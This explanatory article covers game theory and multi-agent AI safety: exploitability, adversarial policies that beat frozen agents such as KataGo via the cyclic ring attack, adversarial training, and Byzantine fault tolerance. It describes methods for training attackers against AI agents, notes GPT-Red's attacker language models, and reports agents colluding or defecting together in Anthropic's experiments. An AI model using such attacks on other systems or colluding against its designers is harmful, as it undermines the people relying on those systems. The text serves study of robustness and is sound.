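# Adversaries, Robustness and Game Theory in Multi-Agent AI Safety

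## Games, equilibria and robustness: the background

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. An agent, in this field, is a program that acts with some autonomy on behalf of a person or a firm, such as a trading program, a warehouse robot, or a language model that writes and runs code. Multi-agent AI safety studies how groups of agents go wrong, and in particular how a group can fail even though each member passed its own tests. Most of the concepts come from game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as the study of how strategic interaction among rational players produces outcomes that none of them may have intended.

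Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition of a multi-agent system. In their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2008) instead describe such systems loosely as autonomous entities with diverging information, diverging interests, or both. This description is useful because it distinguishes differences in information from differences in interests, which cause different problems.

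### One shared problem, or several owners

The field began by studying agents that differed only in the information they had, not in their goals. In June 1980, 22 people met at Endicott House for the first workshop on distributed AI. *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) described their common subject as distributed problem solving, in which several agents work on parts of one shared problem. The machines were "perfectly willing to accommodate one another", and the open question was how to make them a good team. One answer from the workshop was the contract net. A machine with too large a problem splits it up and broadcasts the pieces, idle machines bid for those they can handle, and the first machine awards each piece to the best bidder. Every bid is honest because no machine has anything to gain from a false one.

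By 1994 a separate line of work had grown up using assumptions from economics. Durfee and Rosenschein compared it with distributed problem solving in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*. In distributed problem solving, a designer can build agents to be honest and helpful. In the newer work, the researcher assumes only that each agent maximises its own payoff, and asks under what conditions such agents will choose to be honest and helpful. Durfee and Rosenschein wanted to reserve the name "multi-agent systems" for this newer work, but the broader sense of the term has become standard. They also saw that an observer couldn't tell the two kinds of system apart by watching, because benevolent agents get in each other's way too. In a contract net, for example, an important task can go unclaimed because the one machine suited to it is busy with a job that any of the others could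 have done.

In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups of advanced AI agents were still relatively rare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of their work, *New Report*, added that most of the dynamics the report described had not yet emerged. By August 2026, when Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) appeared, agents were taking on more and more tasks in shared codebases and markets, where they meet agents with different instructions. Anthropic thought it plausible that interactions between agents would outnumber all interactions involving humans before anyone understands what makes the ones between agents go well.

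### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes an action, or a probability for each available action, in every situation a player can face. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise.

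The rules of chess specify the payoffs, but the payoffs of an agent built on a language model result from its instructions and training, and nobody can look them up. An experimenter who tells such an agent to maximise profit is assuming that it follows the instruction.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects, Alice and Bob, sit in separate rooms, and each may stay silent (which counts as cooperating with the other) or confess (defecting). With the numbers in Brilliant's *Game Theory*, an online primer, they serve these terms, in years, Alice's first:

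| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Alice confesses | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If Alice stays silent, Bob serves one year by staying silent and none by confessing. If Alice confesses, he serves three years by staying silent and two by confessing. Confessing is therefore his best response either way, and by the same reasoning it is hers. So both confess and serve two years each, though they would have served only one each if both had stayed silent. Mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes that both players would exchange for another.

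Repetition can change the result. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *p*, and that each player stays silent until the other confesses once, and from then on always confesses. A player who follows this strategy expects to serve 1/(1 − *p*) years in total. A player who confesses at once serves nothing in the first round and two years in every later one, for an expected total of 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Silence is therefore at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. But constant confession is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their overall rewards.

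The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree (both prefer one year each to two years each) and partly conflict. In a common-interest game, the players always receive the same payoff as each other. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses.

Common interest in this sense is a demanding condition. Two agents that want the same prize, which only one can win, have opposed interests. Hammond and colleagues count them as having a common interest only if they win the prize as a team or not at all. A game can also be difficult when the players do have a common interest. Suppose two drivers approach each other, each choosing the left or the right side of the road, and both score 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 if they don't. "Both left" and "both right" are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses by tossing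 a coin, and they fail to coordinate half the time. Neither driver can do better by changing strategy, because both sides give the same expected score against a driver who tosses a coin.

### What a zero-sum game guarantees

Two-player zero-sum games are the one large class in which a player can be safe without knowing anything about the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a player who has to announce a move in advance loses every round against an alert opponent. If the player instead announces only that they will choose each move with probability one third, the opponent can't exploit this, because every reply earns 0 on average.

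John von Neumann proved the general result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. Write *x* and *y* for the two players' strategies, with randomising allowed, and *u*(*x*, *y*) for the average payoff to the first player. Then in every finite two-player zero-sum game

max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*

The left side is what the first player can secure when it commits first and the opponent then chooses the most damaging response. The middle expression is what the first player gets when the opponent has to commit first. In rock-paper-scissors, the two quantities are −1 and +1 without randomising, and both are 0 with it. The number *v* is the value of the game. A strategy that attains the maximum on the left earns at least *v* on average against any opponent. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) takes this guarantee as the standard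 of optimal play. The guarantee also explains how designers of competitive game-playing programs could aim for the strongest possible player without considering who its opponents would be.

For a strategy that falls short of this standard, exploitability measures the shortfall: how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win against it. In the form that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses, for the first player,

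exploitability(*x*) = *v* − min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4. Always playing rock would earn the opponent 0, and always playing scissors would earn −1/4, so paper is the best response. Since the value of the game is 0, the player's exploitability is 1/4. A player who always chooses rock has exploitability 1, and one who chooses each move a third of the time has exploitability 0.

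The rock-heavy player wins an average of 1/4 per round against an opponent who always plays scissors, while the unexploitable mixture only breaks even. A tournament full of scissors players would therefore rank the weaker strategy above the stronger one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for measuring exploitability: tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' flaws but are exploitable themselves.

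Published figures are hard to interpret for two practical reasons. Some works, such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), average the quantity over both players, so a match between the rock-heavy player and the one-third mixture would get a joint score of 1/8 instead of 1/4. The larger difficulty is that computing an exact best response requires the whole game, which is impossible in practice for a game the size of go. Researchers instead train an opponent and measure how much it wins, which gives only a lower bound. If the trained opponent finds no weakness, a better one still might, and researchers who study adversarial policies (strategies trained to beat one particular fixed opponent) look for these missed weaknesses.

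The guarantee does not generally extend beyond two-player zero-sum games, where a single player can have an equilibrium strategy. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* points out that in other games, normally only the whole set of players' strategies is an equilibrium. For example, "keep left" is part of an equilibrium of the driving game, but it scores 0 against a driver who keeps right. Even zero-sum games lose the guarantee when there are three players, because two of them can combine against the third. Most tasks now given to groups of agents involve more than two parties or partly shared interests, and usually both. No single number like exploitability is available for these groups, so one has to specify what kind of trouble the group should withstand.

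### Three sources of trouble

An agent can damage a group because it is faulty, because it pursues its own interest, or because its payoff rises when the others fail. Suppose five agents each estimate how many hours a software migration will take, and the group plans on the average. The honest estimate is 10 hours. If one agent's tool has crashed and returns 0, the average falls to 8. If one agent works for a contractor paid by the hour, it might report 20, which raises the average to 12. It goes no higher because the contractor would then lose the job. If one agent belongs to a competitor that wants the project cancelled, it might report 1,000, which raises the average to 208.

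No single repair covers every problem. Taking the median instead of the average would give the group 10 in all three cases, but if three of the five agents work for contractors, the median is 20 and no way of combining the reports will help. Paying for accurate estimates might help there, but it does nothing about a crashed tool and little about a competitor who values the cancellation more than the fee.

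So "robust" means something different for each source. Against faulty agents, it means that the group still reaches an acceptable result when some stated number of members fail. Researchers already wanted this in 1980; Davis printed Konolige and Nilsson's hope for systems that degrade gracefully because no single agent is indispensable. Redundancy achieves this as long as the faults are independent. If three agents each get a yes-or-no question wrong one time in ten, independently, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent if all three go wrong on the same questions. Groups built from one language model seem to be closer to the second figure than a designer would like. Anthropic found in its experiments that such agents tend to act alike, so a bad decision by one is likely to be a bad decision by many. The extreme case of a faulty agent is the Byzantine agent,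 which may behave in any way at all, including telling different members different things.

When agents are self-interested, robustness is a property of the rules. The rules are robust if no agent gains by departing from the conduct the designer wants, which makes that conduct an equilibrium. Making each agent more competent or more faithful to its owner doesn't ensure this. Hammond and colleagues stress that agents that serve different principals perfectly will still come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge. This is probably the clearest case of a group failing although every member passed its individual test, because each agent was tested for loyalty to its own principal.

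When an agent gains from the others doing worse, robustness means a guaranteed minimum for the group's result, whatever that agent does. In a two-player zero-sum game, this minimum is the value of the game minus the exploitability of the strategy being played. In other settings, the designer first has to state what the attacker can read, what it can send and how many members it can take over, and the guarantee holds only within those limits.

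The two older research traditions studied these problems separately. Durfee and Rosenschein describe two projects on much the same joint planning task. One measured robustness to lost messages and failed agents, with all agents honest. The other studied manipulative, insincere agents and ignored communication failures. The two researchers defended this separation by arguing that nobody can study a system properly while varying everything at once. Agents on an open network face both kinds of problem together and may be unable to tell them apart. Anthropic gave three agents contradictory orders about the same piece of software, and none knew about the others at first. Agents from every model tested soon mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction.

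### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three kinds based on incentives. The kind depends on whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and on whether the agents' objectives are the same, partly different or completely opposed.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite shared goals. Because the agents agree on the best outcome, one can measure miscoordination by how far they fall short of it. The driving game is an example, and it also shows that a group can fail even when each member passes every test. A car that keeps left and a car that keeps right can each drive faultlessly on the roads where their makers tested them, but collide when they share a road.

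Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the word broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game where another outcome would make one agent better off without making any other worse off. Overfishing and a price war between allies therefore count, as do lawsuits and war. The outcome in which Alice and Bob each serve two years also counts, though neither bears the other any ill will.

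Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or that the designers meant to prevent. Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on who is judging. If Alice and Bob both stay silent, they have solved their prisoner's dilemma, but the prosecutor, who separated them to prevent this, would call it collusion. Customers would say the same of sellers who cooperate to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues also apply the term to agents that have no reason to compete but share an aim their designers would reject.

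They expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but they think conflict and collusion may get worse, since a more capable agent pursues a troublesome incentive more effectively. The evidence on miscoordination is mixed so far. Newer models did better on several of Anthropic's tests in 2026, though not on all, and the company concluded that greater intelligence does not produce coordination by itself.

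Seven risk factors, largely independent of the agents' incentives, can lead to any of these failures:

- information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't;
- network effects: a small change in the members or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training and competition favour undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops;
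- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats;
- emergent agency: the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security: attacks become possible that a single agent would not face.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, has adopted the scheme's three failures and seven factors for its multi-agent category. But because the scheme classifies failures by incentives, it has no natural place for an agent that simply makes mistakes. Hammond and colleagues deal with incompetence and vulnerability under the risk factors, chiefly as errors that spread through a network and as openings for attack. Cemri and colleagues instead started from records of what had gone wrong. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that they identified fourteen modes of failure from more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work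 in seven software frameworks. The modes fall into three groups: agents at odds with each other, bad specifications and system design, and failures to check the work or to stop at the right time. An agent can fail in either of the last two ways without any conflict of interest in the system.

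## Opponents trained to exploit a game-playing agent

In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Many of the strongest game-playing programs come from self-play, in which a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Researchers have tested how close these programs come to equilibrium play by training adversarial policies against particular programs, called victims. These policies often beat the victim even though they otherwise play very badly.

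### Freezing the victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the method. The attacker first needs access to a victim that no longer learns. Such a victim responds to each situation with fixed probabilities, so from the attacker's side it is part of the environment, like the friction of the floor in a robot simulator. Suppose that in state *s* the attacker takes action *a*, the victim takes action *b*, and the game moves to a new state drawn from *T*(*s*, *a*, *b*). With the victim frozen, *b* always comes from the same distribution π(*s*), and the attacker faces

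*T*′(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *a*, *b*), with *b* drawn from π(*s*)

This expression has only one decision-maker, so the attacker can treat the game as a one-player problem and tackle it with ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). The reward comes at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The attacker needs to play against the victim many times but doesn't need access to its internals.

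If a rock-paper-scissors victim plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, an attacker who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of rounds and loses 30 per cent. The average gain is 0.1 a round, and no other strategy earns more. An attacker who knew nothing about the victim could discover this by keeping score, but results vary so much from round to round that a gain of 0.1 is two standard errors above zero only after about 280 rounds.

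Always playing paper is a bad strategy in general, because anyone who plays scissors beats it every time. It also works only while the victim stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend assuming a frozen victim by pointing out that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

### Robots that lost to an opponent on the floor

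The victims were simulated robots that another group had trained in pairs by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps. Each attacker trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 per cent as many. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to reach a line. A normally trained blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and seeing it was enough to make the runner move badly.

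Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone did not produce this effect. Gleave and colleagues also gave some runners a fixed, ordinary reading in place of the opponent's real position. These runners did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78 per cent of games, but they beat the adversarial blocker 99 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker therefore won mainly through what the runner observed, and hardly at all by getting in its way.

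The method didn't always work as well. In a sumo game, where an attacker that falls over loses at once, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Retraining a victim against its attacker protected it from that attacker. When the researchers repeated the procedure, a new attacker beat the retrained victim by physically interfering with it.

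These robots were not very good at their games, so weaknesses of this kind may result from mediocre play and disappear as a program improves.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this objection on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to control more of it than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player removes an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that tries out promising sequences of moves before each turn. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much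 stronger than the best human players.

The attacker trained much as KataGo had, with two changes. First, it played against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against early versions from KataGo's training history. As it improved, it moved up to later versions, and then to versions with more search.

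A game of go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by luring KataGo into passing when the scoring rules put the attacker ahead. It was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass too early and trained an attacker again.

The second attacker, which used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation, found a much deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attack beat KataGo in 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

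A team member who is an expert go player learned the trick from the attacker's game records and used it without computer help. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 match in which he had a two-stone head start. Shin had studied the program for months, and said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that head start.

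The attacker is a poor player. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, describes how Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The test was a little unfair because the attacker predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but other novices have beaten it since. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker, so the results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

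### Why self-play leaves holes

Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In the classic version, each player repeatedly finds an exact best response to the average of its opponent's past play. A program that trains only against its latest version is not guaranteed to converge. If version 1 plays rock, version 2 learns paper, version 3 learns scissors and version 4 returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but they all have exploitability 1.

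Some theorists had argued that these circles matter less in games like go, because strong players can mostly be ranked from better to worse. The attack on KataGo is evidence against relying on this. But KataGo kept improving by every ordinary measure, so a better and simpler explanation than circling is that the two sides in self-play share the same mistakes. If KataGo wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, so does the copy it plays against, which then has no reason to attack the ring. Neither side loses games because of the error, so training leaves it in place. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, similarly suspect that an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

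A group in go can't be captured if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that you can roughly tell a real eye from a false one by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent holds. This rule is reliable for ordinary groups but fails for rings, which are groups that loop back on themselves. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and gets rings wrong.

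An early explanation, in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, also blamed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board one neighbourhood at a time. A simple local method of counting a group's free points would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the network would have little incentive in training to learn a better one. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a go program built on a vision transformer, which isn't restricted to neighbourhoods. A retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design can't be the whole cause. The shortage of examples in self-play seems a more likely cause, although nobody has shown this directly.

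### Training on known attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which trains the victim on the attacks. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, have started from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computation as its original training, and it began winning again.

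Tseng and colleagues judged defences mainly by whether the program avoided game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make, and whether an attacker needed a great deal of computation to beat it. They attacked two later KataGo networks and then tried a more thorough defence of their own. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until it could resist the latest attacker, and then trained the attacker to beat the improved victim. The first three rows of the table are from Wang and colleagues and the others are from Tseng and colleagues, except for the 27 per cent, which is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project.

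| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | the same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
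| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on the new attacks too | cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Victim after nine rounds | separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Victim after nine rounds | the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a position where KataGo then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it had trained under the rule and receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

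Adversarial training made attacks require more computation, and more search by the victim helped a good deal against several of them. But adversarial training protects only against attacks very similar to those in the training data. After nine rounds, the victim could beat each of the first eight attackers. The ninth was trained with about a quarter of the computation used to train the victim, and still won 42 per cent of games when the victim searched heavily. The nine attacks look much the same to a human, and all are about equally easy to counter.

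In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. Finding weaknesses with less computation would therefore allow training on many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate method, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a given agent does badly, without training an attacker.

Wu said in the March 2026 interview with Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still called the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in their eyes and in the groups around them, and there are far too many combinations to cover by hand.

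New network designs have also helped. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) mixes convolutional and transformer layers and reports that an adversary program's success rate fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. A new attacker trained against the new network would be a better test, since Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack. The go-analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has released a transformer network that plays more strongly. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against KataGo's new network.

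### Populations and regret

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both point to training methods with a better theoretical basis than plain self-play, such as training against a population of opponents, but neither group tried these methods on Go. Outside games, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares controllers that train against only the latest adversary, against a collection of all earlier ones, or against an adversary that learns alongside them.

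Policy-space response oracles are a systematic version of population training. The procedure keeps a list of strategies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. It then trains a best response to that equilibrium, adds it to the list and repeats.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the list starts with only rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper on the list, the equilibrium is always to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against this mixture, so the procedure stops at the right answer. Training against only the latest version would have cycled through the three moves forever.

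The guarantee follows almost directly from the definitions. If an exact best response wins nothing beyond the value of the game, the current mixture is unexploitable. A finite game has finitely many deterministic strategies and each round adds a new one, so the procedure must stop. In go, however, that could take an astronomical number of rounds. Each best response would also come from a training run that might miss a winning strategy, so stopping would show only that this particular search found no attack. The nine-round experiment also gives some reason for caution, because a new attacker beat the final victim even though the victims had trained on data from all earlier rounds, albeit without the equilibrium weighting.

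Regret minimisation gives a guarantee without calling for a best response at every step. A player's regret after many rounds is how much more per round it would have earned with the best single strategy, against the moves the opponent actually made. Suppose both players have regret of at most ε. Write *x̄* and *ȳ* for their average strategies, and *ū* for the first player's average payoff. Then

max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) ≤ *ū* + ε

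min over *y* of *u*(*x̄*, *y*) ≥ *ū* − ε

The second line holds because the second player wants *u* to be small. The left side of the first line is at least *v*, the value of the game, since the second player can't hold a best-responding opponent below *v*. So *ū* is at least *v* − ε, and by the second line *x̄* earns at least *v* − 2ε against any opponent. The exploitability of *x̄* is therefore at most 2ε.

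Simple rules such as regret matching keep regret low. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used it so far. In rock-paper-scissors, it keeps expected regret below 2√3/√*n* after *n* rounds, whatever the opponent does. If both players follow it for 10,000 rounds, the expected exploitability of their average strategies is below 0.07. This guarantee applies to the average over all of training, so a developer who deploys only the final strategy doesn't get it.

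Counterfactual regret minimisation breaks a large game into its decision points and minimises regret at each one separately. Programs that use it have beaten professional poker players. It is hard to apply to games with very many states, such as go, which has about 10^172. This obstacle may not be permanent, since a related method reached strong play in Stratego, whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than go's. However, that method relies on neural networks and approximations, so only training a new attacker against the resulting program could show whether it has exploitable weaknesses.

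### A third player removes the guarantee

All of this depends on the game having only two players. Suppose three players each secretly choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. The game is zero-sum. When all three toss fair coins, each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time and loses 2, and gains 1 in the half of rounds when another player is the odd one out. Each player's average payoff is 0, and none can do better by changing strategy alone, so tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium.

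If the other two players always match each other, the remaining coin-tosser differs from them half the time and pays 2 each time it does. It therefore loses 1 a round on average, even though it is still playing its equilibrium strategy. It can't avoid this loss if the pair follow a shared random sequence, because any choice it makes is wrong half the time. If they always chose heads, it could learn to choose heads too and lose nothing. The pair can match without any agreement, for example if they are two copies of one program started from the same random seed.

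The third player can still calculate its worst case by treating the pair as a single opponent. This gives a two-player zero-sum game with a value of −1 to the third player. The minimax theorem applies to that game, but it guarantees only that the third player can keep its average loss to at most 1 a round.

Regret minimisation doesn't help either. When the pair follow a shared random sequence, all three players have zero regret on average, because no fixed choice would have earned any of them more. The proof above fails with three players because it requires one player's gain to be the other's loss. Shared interests cause a different difficulty. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because in a partly cooperative activity such as driving, even the best available strategy may be exploitable. For example, braking for anyone who swerves into the lane is good driving, but others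 can take advantage of it.

### From go programs to language-model agents

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been an easy game in which to make an agent robust. Go programs are far better than any human, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and there is no conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. An agent built on a language model usually has none of these advantages, and an opponent can send it almost any text. They argue that if nobody can yet make a Go program robust, more open-ended systems will probably be harder to secure.

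This is a good argument against assuming that a more capable agent will also be robust, but it is weaker as a prediction of how language-model agents will fail. Wang and colleagues concede that go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo learned by playing itself, so nothing outside its own games could correct a mistake both sides shared, whereas a language model learns first from text by a great many people. Nobody can explain rings to KataGo, but an operator can describe a known trick in a language model's instructions. The model might not act on that warning under pressure.

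Training an attacker also requires a victim that doesn't change. The cyclic attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, with unlimited games against a fixed network. Anyone can train an attacker the same way against a model they can download, but a company that serves a model over the internet can limit queries, look for suspicious patterns and change the model. Attacks can also transfer from one system to another, but trained attackers transferred poorly in go. The one trained against KataGo won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who understood the attack did much better, and used it to beat several different programs. This is worrying for language-model agents, because attacks on them are often already written in words that anyone can copy.

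Success is harder to measure outside games. A game of go has a winner, but when two agents negotiate or share a codebase, the experimenter has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains attacking and defending language models against each other, checks that each attack is legitimate and gives the attacker no reward if it isn't. Its attackers often settled on one narrow class of attack, much as each go attacker settled on one kind of ring. Training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, made the attackers look for each defender's weaknesses.

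*GPT-Red* also reports, as a sign of healthy training, that its attackers moved on to new strategies when the defenders learned to resist the old ones. The go victims went through the same cycle for nine rounds, but the last victim, playing at 512 visits, still lost 81 per cent of games to an attacker from outside the series that had used less than 5 per cent as much training computation as the victim. A defender's record against the attackers it trained with is therefore poor evidence of robustness. A better test is to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it.

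## Faulty and dishonest members of a problem-solving team

When a team of agents works on a problem, the agent that spoils the result is usually a member of the team. It may be broken, mistaken or lying, and the others often can't tell which. Engineers of reliable computers faced this problem decades before language models. A component that stops working is fairly easy to notice, but one that sends different readings to each half of the system is harder to deal with, because the two halves then act on different information.

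### The Byzantine generals problem

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for generals camped around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger and have to agree on whether to attack or retreat, but some may be traitors. If each general sends an opinion to all the others and follows the majority, a traitor can send "attack" to some and "retreat" to others, so the loyal generals may count different votes and reach different decisions.

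Voting would work if each general had a reliable way to send one value to all the others. Lamport and colleagues therefore studied a single commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, under two conditions:

- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Three generals can't guarantee both conditions if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the lieutenants are Carol and Dan, and each tells the other what the commander ordered. Carol hears "attack" from the commander, and Dan tells her that he heard "retreat". Either Dan is lying about a loyal commander's order, or a disloyal commander gave them different orders. Carol receives the same messages in both cases, so she has to act the same way. If Dan is the liar, she must attack, because the commander is loyal. She must therefore attack whenever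 the commander tells her to, whatever Dan reports. By the same reasoning, Dan must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A disloyal commander can then order Carol to attack and Dan to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants will obey different orders.

A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* traitors. Suppose some method let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two roles, which the method can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor. Since they can't, no such method exists. Two traitors require seven generals, and three require ten. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower these numbers.

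Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three reports it has. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, which is a majority whatever the traitor reports. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three reports and make the same decision. This takes nine messages, but with seven generals and two traitors, the lieutenants also have to pass on the reports they receive from each other, and a single order takes 156 messages.

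This assumes that messages arrive intact, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that everyone can tell when a message is missing. It also assumes that nobody can prove what someone else told them. If the generals sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, they can cope with any number of traitors. Dan can no longer invent a "retreat" order, because he would have to show Carol one with the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, Carol and Dan can compare them, see that the commander is disloyal, and follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating.

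Software agents can sign messages with little computation, so they can often avoid the 3*f* + 1 limit. But a signature only proves who sent a message. If an agent signs a wrong answer and sends it to everyone, the honest members will agree on what it said. Whether the group reaches the right answer depends on how it combines the members' answers and how many of those answers are wrong.

### Majority votes and shared errors

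Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and the group takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least three of them are right with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

In a team of five, if one member is always wrong, three of the other four have to be right. If two are always wrong, the other three all have to be right.

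| Team of five | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 94% |
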